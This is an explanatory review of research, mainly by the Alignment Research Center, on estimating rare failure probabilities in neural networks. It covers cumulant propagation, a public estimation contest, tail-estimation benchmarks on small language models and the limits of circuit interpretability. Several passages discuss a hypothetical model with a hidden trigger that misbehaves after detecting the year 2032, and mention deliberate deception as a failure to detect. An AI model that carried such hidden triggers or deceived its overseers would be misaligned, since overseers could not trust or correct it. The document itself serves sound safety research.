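They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^K as the width n grows, where K is the highest order tracked. When the target error is small enough, their fastest version takes 1/n as long as sampling, up to a constant factor. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which don't include ReLUs, but the measured errors for ReLU networks followed the same pattern.

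### Why tails need higher orders

Replacing the last activation function with a step function that returns 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise lets the same algorithm estimate a probability. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3. But departures from a Gaussian that are negligible for an average can matter a lot in the tail.

A standard approximation, the first-order Edgeworth correction, shows how large the effect is. For a variable Z with mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant κ3,

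P(Z > x) ≈ 1 − Φ(x) + (κ3/6)(x² − 1)φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is below x, and φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. With κ3 = 0.1, which is about the value in the example with 256 activations, the correction is zero at x = 1. At x = 3 it raises the probability from 0.00135 to about 0.0019, an increase of 44 percent. At x = 5 it raises the probability from 2.9 × 10^-7 to 8.8 × 10^-7, which is about three times as high. An estimator that tracks only means and covariances would miss this entirely, since a third cumulant doesn't change either of them.

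The correction fails further out in the tail. If κ3 is −0.1 instead, the formula gives a negative probability at x = 5. More terms would help, but with any fixed number of terms the approximation becomes useless far enough into the tail. An estimator that stops at third order should therefore improve on a Gaussian for moderately rare events and fail for extremely rare ones.

### Results for random networks

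ARC's researchers tested networks with 4 to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers, tracking cumulants up to fourth order. They treated the average output over about 17 billion random inputs as the true answer. At width 256, the best versions of the method outperformed random sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. In some cases with four layers, they matched the error of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. Results were similar with two other activation functions.

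The tail test used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the last of which applied the step function, and tracked cumulants up to third order. This took about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability drops below 1 in 5,695, or about 1.8 × 10^-4. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30 percent for probabilities 100 times lower, around 1.8 × 10^-6. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says only that the algorithm "sometimes" achieves this.

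This is a large improvement over sampling. An event of probability 1.8 × 10^-6 has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in 5,695 samples. Direct sampling would need about 6 million samples, more than a thousand times as many, to estimate that probability to within 30 percent.

The other methods in the test help show where the accuracy came from. One used random samples to measure the mean and variance of the value entering the step function, and assumed that the value was Gaussian. Calculating the mean and variance by cumulant propagation instead gave similar results, so most of the error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. A second method also measured the third cumulant from samples, which improved accuracy. Calculating the third cumulant from the weights improved it further, presumably because that cumulant is hard to measure accurately with a few thousand samples. This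 is direct evidence that an estimate from the weights can contain information about the tail that a small sample doesn't.

Cumulant propagation remained the best method down to probabilities of around 2 × 10^-8, nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695. Below that, no method was much better than guessing zero. The test therefore reached events too rare for a small sample, but it was still far from the 10^-18 of Neyman's example. Tracking more orders might extend the range, but the researchers reported tail results only for third order.

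The comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. On real hardware, ARC's code often took longer than sampling, although for networks with two hidden layers it was still faster for the same accuracy. The researchers attribute the slowness mainly to unoptimized code and expect more programming work to fix it.

The estimates also change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can minimize them. In a small demonstration, ARC's researchers trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using cumulant propagation to estimate the difference between their outputs. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation per step. One possible reason is that the estimates have a consistent bias, whereas errors from random samples tend to cancel over many steps. The loss was an ordinary average, so nobody has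 yet used the method to train a network to avoid a rare event.

### Depth and trained weights

Cumulant propagation gets worse as networks get deeper, because each layer adds approximation errors and later layers pass them on. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth. At width 256 with eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version of cumulant propagation did worse than sampling. In narrow, deep networks, tracking more orders sometimes increased the error.

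ARC's researchers conjecture that the mean squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the order of propagation. At width 256, going from 4 layers to 32 would multiply this limit by 8² = 64 for second-order propagation and by 8³ = 512 for third-order. In their tests, the error grew roughly as L^K. They think an algorithm whose error doesn't grow this way with depth is possible, but they don't have one.

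A more fundamental restriction is that the method requires random weights. It relies on each weight matrix mixing many activations in an unstructured way, so that the result is nearly Gaussian. Training can make a few specific higher-order cumulants large. For example, if a network misbehaves only when three particular neurons fire together, the important cumulant may be one of millions of third-order cumulants, or one of much higher order that the algorithm never calculates. ARC hopes that advice could identify which cumulants to track in a trained network, but the May 2026 results don't test this.

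### A contest on deeper networks

ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd then invited the public to find better algorithms through the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates its average output within a fixed number of arithmetic operations. They may use any method, including sampling. When ARC announced the contest, it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic and to use no black-box sampling.

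That expectation didn't hold in Phase 1, the first prize round. Its networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, which is very unfavorable for cumulant propagation. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best-performing methods tended to be variations of sampling.

*A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026), a Phase 1 entry, refines sampling by running the network on 66,048 carefully chosen inputs instead of random ones. These networks have no constant terms, so doubling the input doubles the output. The input's length therefore contributes only a known factor, and the method needs to average only over directions. It uses 129 sets of 256 mutually perpendicular directions, together with their opposites. These are spread so evenly that they give the exact average of any polynomial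 of degree five or less. By the entrant's measurements, such polynomials account for about 36 percent of the variation in the network's output.

The method also calculates the means in the first layer and the variances in the second layer directly from the weights. But about 94 percent of its arithmetic is running most of the chosen inputs through the network, so it is mainly sampling.

On 100 new networks, the entry had a mean squared error of 2.6 × 10^-7 and used 41 percent of the budget. The full budget allows about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. Based on the variance given in the write-up, plain random sampling with that many runs would have an error of about 3 × 10^-6, roughly twelve times as high. Cumulant propagation did worse than plain sampling. The entrant measured an error of 6.8 × 10^-5 for a version that took little computation and 7.2 × 10^-6 for one that used three times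 the budget. These are the entrant's own figures, but they agree with AIcrowd's summary and with ARC's earlier finding that cumulant propagation gets worse with depth.

For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The ratio of depth to width is now 1 to 64, the same as in ARC's successful tests with four layers of 256 neurons. But by the operation counts in ARC's paper, third-order propagation on these networks would take about four times the contest's budget, while second-order propagation would take about 6 percent of it.

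Combining the two approaches looks promising at this size. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a write-up of an early Phase 2 entry, describes an estimate that is 75 percent covariance propagation and 25 percent random sampling and uses about 9 percent of the budget. Combining them makes sense if their errors differ. In Phase 1, by contrast, skibidi toilet calculated that mixing in an analytic estimate would help only if its error were below about 1.85 × 10^-6. The low-compute cumulant estimate's error was more than 35 times that.

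Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. An entrant's post on AIcrowd's forum says the winners would be announced on 15 November, but a search in early December found no final results for either phase, so it is unclear whether the winning entry in Phase 2 was mechanistic, refined sampling or a mixture of the two. AIcrowd's statement on Phase 1 describes the leading methods in general terms but doesn't identify a winner.

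The published write-ups may not be representative either. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey posted on the contest forum, cites one entrant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all without any public description. ARC awards separate prizes for the algorithms that most improve its understanding. In ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the judges say they are most interested in mechanistic methods and less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling. A mechanistic entry could therefore win one of these prizes without being the most accurate.

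The contest is evidence against the idea that mechanistic methods already compete with sampling on deep networks. It doesn't refute ARC's matching sampling principle, which is a conjecture about the best possible estimator, not the ones people found in a few months. The contest also didn't measure tail probabilities. Evenly chosen inputs estimate an average very well, but 66,048 of them will almost certainly miss an event with a probability of 10^-9.

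### Tests on small language models

Researchers have a benchmark for language models that measures rare events directly. In 2024, Wu and Hilton tested four methods on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. These transformers had one, two or four layers and had learned to predict text and Python code, but they were very small even by 2024 standards.

The rare event was the model choosing one particular token, out of a vocabulary of 48,262, as the most likely continuation of a random input. Wu and Hilton used eight kinds of input, such as random hexadecimal characters, English words in random order, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random text in capitals. The random tokens were always drawn independently. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities, then usually picked 256 target tokens with probabilities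 between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each method was limited to roughly 65,536 model runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of the targets even once.

Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. If such a method makes an input 1,000 times more likely than it normally is, each success with that input counts as a thousandth of a success. The simpler method adjusts the probability of each input token separately, using gradients to find tokens that push the model toward the target. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can also find combinations of tokens that work only together.

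The other two methods fit a distribution to the model's internal values or outputs and extrapolate into the tail. The simpler one, Gaussian Logit Difference, looks at the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and treats it as Gaussian. The more interesting one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses the presumption of independence:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the final activations, a list of 512 numbers for each input, just before the model turns them into scores for the tokens.
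2. Rescale and rotate these lists so that the numbers are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1.
3. Find the smallest change from the average activations that would make the model choose the target token. This gives a direction in the space of activations.
4. Split each list into two parts, a component along this direction and everything else.
5. Presume that the two parts are independent, and combine every first part with every second part. This gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial lists of activations.
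6. Report the fraction of these for which the target token would have the highest score.

For each second part, the first parts that lead to the target token lie in a single interval. The method can therefore sort the first parts and quickly count those in the interval, without going through all 4.3 billion combinations.

When two independent Gaussian parts contribute equally to an event of probability p, the method needs about 1/√p samples to find it, compared with 1/p for plain sampling. For p = 10^-9, that means about 32,000 samples instead of a billion. Recombining the parts doesn't help if only one of them matters.

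Step 2 guarantees that the two parts are uncorrelated, but their independence is only an assumption. For example, if z is a standard Gaussian, z and z² are uncorrelated even though z determines z².

The table gives each method's Itakura–Saito loss (lower is better), averaged over the eight kinds of input. The constant guess represents plain sampling, which would nearly always return zero.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
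|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

QLD was better than plain sampling but worse than both kinds of importance sampling. It had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input, the one-layer model with Spanish tokens. Its advantage over the constant guess fell from 32 percent with one layer to 18 percent with four. This is discouraging for a method meant for much larger models, although three small models aren't enough to establish a trend.

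None of the methods was accurate in absolute terms. On the four-layer model, QLD's average loss equals the loss from overestimating every probability by a factor of about 22, or underestimating every one by a factor of almost 5. The best method's average loss equals the loss from overestimating every probability by a factor of about 11.

When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its estimates improved but then leveled off, and they were still less accurate than those from importance sampling. A larger sample reduces random error, so the remaining error probably came from QLD's assumption of independence.

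Importance sampling still has to find inputs that cause the event, and in this benchmark gradients often led to them. The benchmark contained no event designed to be impossible to find by search, so the results are weak evidence about the cases where ARC wants estimates from network internals.

### How the scoring changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and kinds of input and found that QLD tends to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest events. This could happen if activations far in the target's direction usually come from inputs that also raise a rival token's score. QLD would pair those extreme values with second parts from ordinary inputs, where the rival's score is low, so the target would get the highest score too often.

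Wu and Hilton's scores partly hid this bias. Many of their estimates were exactly zero, which gives an infinite Itakura–Saito loss, so before scoring they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. They didn't fit the formula to the token being scored, but the adjustment can still correct estimates that are consistently too high or too low. Nobody could make this adjustment in practice, because it requires the true probabilities that the method is supposed to estimate.

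Parulekar and Liu designed a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so they could score the raw estimates. The loss also has a parameter that sets how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. Without the adjustment, importance sampling did less well, because for the rarest tokens it often found no successful input and returned zero.

They also introduced a method that splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations and measures how close each comes to producing the target token. It discards those below a threshold, replaces them with copies of the survivors, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall back below the threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats until the survivors produce the target. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each round. For example, if half survived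 each of 30 rounds, the estimate would be 2^-30, or about 10^-9.

When the loss penalized over- and underestimates roughly equally, this method was the best of all on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better when the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, as Itakura–Saito loss does. Under Itakura–Saito loss, an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. A method that usually overestimates is therefore relatively safe under this loss, even when its typical error is larger.

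A developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates. But nothing in QLD keeps its estimates above the true values, and it could underestimate if the two parts were related differently. Its bias on single tokens from three tiny models is weak evidence about its bias on behaviors such as deliberate deception.

The new method also needs assumptions about the tail. It draws new activations from a fitted distribution that treats the rescaled coordinates as independent, rather than recombining parts of real activations. When Parulekar and Liu tuned the method, a Gaussian typically had about five times the loss of a distribution with heavier tails. Even the heavier-tailed version sometimes gave severe underestimates, particularly for hexadecimal inputs, which they traced to a poor fit in the tail. The method can also count activations that no actual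 text would produce, a problem Xu also saw in joint models of a network's layers.

Some of the apparent error at the lowest probabilities comes from the benchmark itself. An event with a probability of 10^-9 should occur about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the measured frequency used as the true probability has a standard error of almost 50 percent. That error is small compared with the methods' typical errors, but it makes comparisons on the rarest tokens less reliable.

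### Did any of these methods use surprise accounting?

None of these methods used an explanation scored in bits, so their results are evidence about ways of estimating probabilities, and only indirectly about surprise accounting.

The random networks had no learned structure to explain, so by ARC's standard a complete explanation of them should have zero bits. The millions of cumulants that the algorithm calculates wouldn't add any surprise, because they follow from the weights and the presumption of independence.

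The language models did have learned structure, but QLD's only information about it was the measured activations and the direction for each target token. Its overestimates show what can go wrong when an estimator assumes independence and has no description of how the parts are related. In principle, an explanation could describe how the two parts depend on each other, which the estimator could use to correct the probability. Nobody has shown that minimizing total surprise would find such an explanation. There is reason to doubt that it would, because an error in a very small probability adds almost nothing to the total.

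Researchers could use Wu and Hilton's benchmark to test whether explanations with lower bit totals give better tail estimates. They would write or train several explanations of the same small model, count the bits in each, and compare the resulting tail estimates with the known probabilities for the target tokens. A positive result would be the first direct evidence that the score is useful for rare events.

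## Could circuit-level interpretability supply the same estimates?

Circuit analysis has already produced numerical estimates for small networks, though none for an event too rare to sample. Nobody at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) seems to claim that it could never produce one. Eric Neyman comes closest in ARC's 2025 post on competing with sampling, where he predicts that neural networks will generally contain mathematical structures too complex for people to understand fully. A partial understanding might still give a useful estimate.

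Christiano's position is milder. "Ambitious" mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer networks, sometimes thoroughly enough that developers could train against the results. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls this quite similar to ARC's own agenda and thinks people should analyze it in the same way, but he considers ARC's approach significantly more likely to work. He gives ARC only about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, so he considers both approaches unlikely to succeed. Hilton recommended low probability estimation to interpretability researchers as a way to show that their methods are useful.

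### Readable features without an estimate

The best evidence for pessimism comes from a network with 432 parameters in ARC's *AlgZoo* collection. Its task is to read ten numbers, one at a time, and give the position of the second largest. Its running state has 16 neurons, and it is right on 95.3 percent of random Gaussian sequences.

ARC's researchers found that several of its neurons have clear roles. Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes on the sum of the two neurons' old values, and neuron 4 takes on the amount by which the new input exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. For the inputs 2, 5 and 3, the pair goes from (0, 2) to (2, 3) to (5, 0), and its sum is always the running maximum. (The real weights only approximate this, and the maximum starts at zero, so negative inputs don't register.)

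Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on this pair. Neuron 7 measures how far the newest input falls short of the maximum. Neurons 1 and 6 measure the same thing with one recent input left out of the maximum. This is useful because leaving out an input lowers the maximum only if that input was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest input. The researchers extended the idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which uses a leave-one-out maximum for each of the ten positions and is 99 percent accurate.

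But none of this gave them a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have many connections and no obvious role. The researchers couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to ones in the hand-built network, and their approximations got worse for the more complicated neurons. If they had used the hand-built network's 99 percent accuracy as their estimate, they would have been off by 3.7 percentage points. Testing the trained network on about 33 random samples would typically give an equally good estimate. The trained network also makes nearly five times as many errors as the hand-built one, so most of its errors must come from something the hand-built network doesn't reproduce.

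Approximate symmetries were enough for the 32-parameter network, which has four neurons, takes in three numbers and is 98.5 percent accurate. Each neuron is either on or off at each step, so there are at most 2^12, or 4,096, on-off patterns, and patterns that nearly mirror each other can share a calculation. The analysis also led to a hand-built version of the network that is 99.99 percent accurate. For the 432-parameter network, the same count gives an upper limit of 2^160 patterns, or about 10^48. Most of those can't occur, but there are still too many left to go through one by one.

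ARC has set an open challenge to produce a mechanistic estimate that matches random sampling on the larger network. Its researchers expect this to require a mostly automatic combination of feature analysis and the symmetry methods that worked on the smaller network. No solution seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The AIcrowd page for the contest on random networks calls white-box methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

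### How much current methods cover

Circuit researchers have studied far larger models than these, but they usually explain only part of what a model does. An attribution graph, for example, traces how a language model chose its next token for one prompt. The graph describes a substitute model, in which more readable features replace some of the original neurons. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, the substitute for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts.

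Sparse autoencoders also lose information. In 2024, OpenAI's researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. In 2025, they trained small language models with nearly all weights set to zero. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Smaller circuits are easier to read, but they don't necessarily cover more of the model's behavior.

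These figures measure different things, and newer methods may do better. Still, they are all a long way from 99.9 percent.

The usual definition of a circuit doesn't require it to account for a network's behavior on every input. One test replaces the activations of a few components with those from a different input, then checks whether the output changes as it should. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) counts a set of components as a circuit if this works more often than some threshold, such as 90 or 95 percent of the time. By that standard, the smallest circuit can differ in size between networks that behave identically. All 30 of the paper's recurrent networks were 100 percent accurate, but at the 90 percent threshold ten needed two components, nineteen needed three and one needed four. In one language model, the smallest circuit at the 95 percent threshold grew from two components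 to three and then shrank back to two during the second half of training.

Measuring precisely how well a circuit works also takes many tests. In the paper's audits of circuit claims, the number of tests needed grew with the inverse square of the difference being measured, so detecting a difference one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many tests.

### What an unexplained 0.1 percent can hide

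Suppose a circuit perfectly accounts for a model's behavior on 99.9 percent of inputs and implies that the model fails on one in a billion of them. The circuit doesn't show how often the model fails on the other 0.1 percent, so the overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 10^-9, if the model never fails on those inputs, to about 10^-3, if it always does. If the model fails on more than about one in a million of the unexplained inputs, they contribute more failures than the explained ones.

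Ordinary testing can't easily establish that. A million random samples would include about 1,000 of the unexplained inputs. If the model handled all of them safely, its failure rate on such inputs could still be around 3 in 1,000, or 3 × 10^-6 overall. Three million samples drawn only from the unexplained inputs, with no failures, would lower the overall limit to 10^-9. Ordinary sampling would need 3 billion to do the same. Knowing exactly where the circuit stops working could reduce the number of tests by a factor of 1,000, but only if researchers can generate those inputs directly, because finding them by running the model on random inputs would take just as many runs as ordinary sampling.

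A circuit can also explain 99.9 percent of the variance in an internal value and still give a poor estimate of the failure rate. Suppose again that a failure occurs when the value is at least six standard deviations above its mean, which has a Gaussian probability of about 10^-9. If the unexplained 0.1 percent of the variance is also Gaussian and unrelated to the rest, ignoring it lowers the estimate by only about 2 percent. But the unexplained part could be zero on nearly every input and add ten standard deviations on one input in 100,000. Its variance would be the same, but the failure rate would be about 10^-5, which is 10,000 times the estimate.

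This is a serious objection to using today's circuits to estimate tail probabilities, but it applies to unreadable explanations too. One that left out the same 0.1 percent would give the same wrong answer.

### From a readable mechanism to a proof

The best evidence against the strong claim comes from networks that people understood well enough to prove things about. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers that take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The team trained 151 of them, which averaged 99.92 percent accuracy. ARC funded the project.

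Each transformer has a single attention layer, which gives every number in the sequence a share of attention and combines information from the numbers in proportion to their shares. The researchers examined the weights and found that a number's share grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one. In the sequence 10, 50, 47, 20, the 50 therefore gets about 40 times as much attention as the 47. The layer then copies to the output whichever number has the most attention. The order of the sequence hardly matters, since average accuracy stayed practically the same when the researchers removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position.

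They turned this description into 102 ways of proving a lower limit on accuracy. Three of them show the trade-off:

| What the proof checks | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Only worst cases within groups of those sequences | about 2 million | 70.2% |

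The 34-million-operation proof relies on how attention mixes information. To show that a transformer is right on 10, 50, 47, 20, the proof only has to show that the transformer is right on simpler sequences made from the largest number (50), the last number (20) and at most one of the others. Each simpler sequence covers many longer ones, so the proof has far fewer to check. It takes about four million times fewer operations than checking everything, and loses less than five percentage points.

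The shortest proofs depend most on understanding the network. Some of them have to find the worst case for a sum of two terms that share a variable. The quick method takes the worst case of each term separately, as if the variable could have two values at once. The researchers knew from their analysis which terms barely change when certain variables do, and used this to regroup the sum. That raised the proven accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with roughly the same number of operations. The parts of the proofs they couldn't shorten seemed to be the ones they didn't understand.

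The accuracy of the description also mattered. In some proofs, the researchers replaced a transformer's table of attention strengths with a single simple pattern. The closer the real table was to that pattern, the higher the accuracy they could prove for the transformer, even when the proofs were the same length.

These proofs are still far too weak for rare events. A proven accuracy of 95.31 percent allows a failure rate as high as 4.69 percent, nearly 60 times the true one. The main reason is that a proof has to allow for the worst case. If 10,000 errors of 0.01 all have the same sign, they add up to 100, but if their signs are random, the total is typically about 1. Gross and colleagues found that when they approximated each matrix behind the attention table separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suggested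 replacing worst-case limits with heuristic estimates of the typical case.

### From a proof to an estimate

Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, did this for a transformer with the same design that finds the largest of ten different numbers. There are about 5 × 10^17 possible inputs, so nobody could check them all. The estimate takes about three seconds:

1. Choose a value for the largest number in the sequence.
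2. Estimate how much attention the transformer gives to the largest number and to the others, presuming that the others' attention scores are independent.
3. Use this to estimate the distribution of the transformer's score for each possible answer.
4. Estimate the probability that the transformer gives to the correct answer.
5. Repeat for every possible largest number, and average the results.

The method stores each distribution as ten numbers, the average of each tenth of the distribution. To combine two quantities, it assumes they are independent, calculates the result for all 100 pairs of numbers, sorts the results, and averages each successive group of ten.

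For the trained transformer, Wu estimated an average probability of 0.99992 on the correct answer, and the measured value was 0.99990. The estimated error was therefore 0.008 percent and the measured error 0.010 percent, much closer than any of the short proofs came. The comparison isn't exact, because the proofs cover sequences of four numbers and consider only whether the answer is right. But according to the Alignment Research Center, Wu's argument roughly follows the 34-million-operation proof and differs mainly in approximating the error terms instead of bounding them. The human analysis was much the same, so most of the improvement probably came from not requiring a proof.

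This transformer has about 8,500 parameters, judging by the sizes of its matrices. That is almost 20 times as many as the 432-parameter network in ARC's open challenge, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to whether people can turn their understanding of a network into an estimate. The transformer uses each of its matrices once, and one simple pattern dominates its attention. The smaller network repeatedly applies the same 256 weights to its state, so small errors in a description of it can build up.

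Wu's method did less well on 100 copies of the transformer with random noise added to the weights, overestimating accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points on average. Random sampling would match that typical error with at most 400 samples, which a computer could run in much less than three seconds. Overestimating accuracy is also the more dangerous kind of error, because it means underestimating failures.

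The method also could not estimate a tail probability without changes. It divides each distribution into ten groups, so an event with a probability of 10^-9 is lost in the average of the highest or lowest tenth.

Wu hadn't counted the argument's total surprise but strongly suspected that it used more bits than training could have supplied. If so, the analysis wasn't a complete explanation by ARC's standard, even though it was readable and gave an accurate number for the trained network.

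### Finding a trigger

A circuit could be useful even without an estimate, if it showed what would make the network fail. After Hilton described the model that misbehaves once it detects the year 2032, an audience member asked whether the important thing was to find the 2032 feature, and whether anyone would still need the probability. Hilton replied that the estimation problem is meant to motivate algorithms that find such structures, so that developers can select against them. Hilton also hoped that once researchers can see such a structure inside a model, they could simply remove it.

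A partial explanation can be enough to find a trigger. If a circuit analysis correctly identifies three neurons that cause a failure whenever they fire together, the failure rate is at least the rate at which they fire together. Showing that the failure rate is low is much harder, because it requires ruling out every other route to failure. A partial circuit can give a lower bound on a tail probability but not an upper bound, which developers need to show that a model is safe.

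For example, Gross and colleagues found that their transformers copy numbers above about 6 reliably, but not necessarily smaller ones. Only about one in 7,000 sequences contains only numbers from 0 to 6, so a thousand random samples would probably include none. Someone who had read the weights would know to test all 2,401 of these sequences. The model might handle them correctly, but they are an obvious place to look for errors.

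This works only if the analysis can detect a mechanism that is not in use. An attribution graph describes a model's response to a particular prompt, so it can't show a trigger that the prompt doesn't activate. Features learned from ordinary activations can miss such a trigger for a similar reason. Gross and colleagues had an advantage because they read the mechanism from the weights, but their transformers had only one layer.

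### Readability, completeness and an estimator

The strong claim combines three separate issues: whether people can read the explanation, whether it covers everything relevant, and whether there is an algorithm that turns it into a number. The examples so far combine them in different ways:

| Network | Can people read the mechanism? | Does the explanation cover the whole network? | Is there an estimator? | Result |
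|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 parameters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 parameters | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 parameters | 5 of 16 neurons | No | No | No competitive estimate |
| Largest-of-ten transformer | Yes | Approximately | Yes | Accurate when trained, too optimistic with added noise |
| Wide, shallow random networks | Nothing to read | Yes, by assumption | Yes | Better than sampling, even for some rare events |
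| Small language models (Quadratic Logit Decomposition) | No | No | Yes | Better than plain sampling, worse than importance sampling |

Readability doesn't seem to produce the estimates. The only accurate tail estimates in the table are for random networks, which have no learned mechanism to read. In the 432-parameter network, people can read several features but have no way to get a competitive estimate from them.

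An explanation that people can read can also help an algorithm make good estimates. Hilton said that in ARC's practical algorithms, the advice given to an estimator might be something like the singular value decomposition of a matrix, which breaks a table of numbers into simple patterns ranked by importance. Gross and colleagues used the same decomposition to find the attention pattern in their transformers, a result that people can understand.

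Getting any number requires an estimator, and most circuit research has not used one. This is probably the easier gap to fill. Wu's method shows that researchers can build an estimator around a mechanism they already understand, and ARC's methods for random networks could in principle take a circuit as a list of relations to track.

For tail probabilities, completeness is the harder requirement. An explanation that omits a mechanism operating on one input in 100,000 can still give an accurate average, but it can't give an accurate estimate of a failure rate of 10^-9. Readability matters mainly because people can understand only a limited amount. They understood all of a 32-parameter network, but only about a third of the neurons in the next one they studied closely.

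One theoretical argument supports the word "never", at least in the worst case. ARC's 2026 overview of its agenda concludes that ordinary mechanistic analysis would be hopeless if somebody scrambled the finished weights to hide how they work. But so would any automatic method that started from those weights, even one whose explanations people couldn't read. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by monitoring training, and people who study circuits could do that too.

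The case for ARC's approach over circuit analysis therefore depends on whether an automatic search can cover much more of a network than people can. Christiano thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but he gives less than even odds that finding them is practical.

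## Can such explanations be found for models trained on real data?

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have found such an explanation for any model trained on real data. ARC's researchers expect to find one because they believe that every sufficiently surprising behavior has an explanation, and they hope that an algorithm can find it with about as much computation as training used to produce the behavior. The belief is a claim about mathematics in general, and ARC has tried to state it precisely enough for someone to disprove it.

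### Does an explanation always exist?

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a February 2025 post, starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, the idea that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason. If threes made up 11 percent of pi's digits instead of 10, mathematicians would expect somebody to find out why, even if nobody could prove it. Chebyshev's bias is a real example. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation, but when ARC published the post, the only proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved.

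The principle doesn't apply to every oddity. Hilton explains that how surprising something is depends on how many bits it takes to specify. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1 percent chance of happening, about ten will happen by luck, so a reason is needed only if far more than ten happen.

Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, found the principle dubious and pointed to the Hadamard conjecture as a possible counterexample. The conjecture is that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. If we presume that the pairs of rows are unrelated, the expected number of such 20 by 20 grids is about 10^-23. Yet mathematicians can build them using number theory, so there is a reason that grids of this size exist. Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that mathematicians overwhelmingly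 expect the conjecture to be true, but that nobody at ARC could find a simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to the view that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple explanation.

### A version that could be false

ARC's researchers wanted a formal version of the principle about circuits. They first considered circuits that output TRUE for every input, like the one in Hilton's worked example. This didn't work, partly because an algorithm could check fairly reliably that a circuit always outputs TRUE by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. Also, many deep random circuits give the same output for every input, so a circuit that always outputs TRUE isn't much of a coincidence.

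They settled on reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random scrambling, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 should. The chance that none does is about e^-1024, or 10^-445.

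Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in ten zeros into an output ending in ten ones. ARC's conjecture is that there is always some reason, and that a computer can check it. More precisely, there should be a reasonably fast verifier that takes a circuit and a string of advice and meets two conditions:

1. For every circuit with the property, some advice of reasonable length makes the verifier accept.
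2. For 99 percent of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

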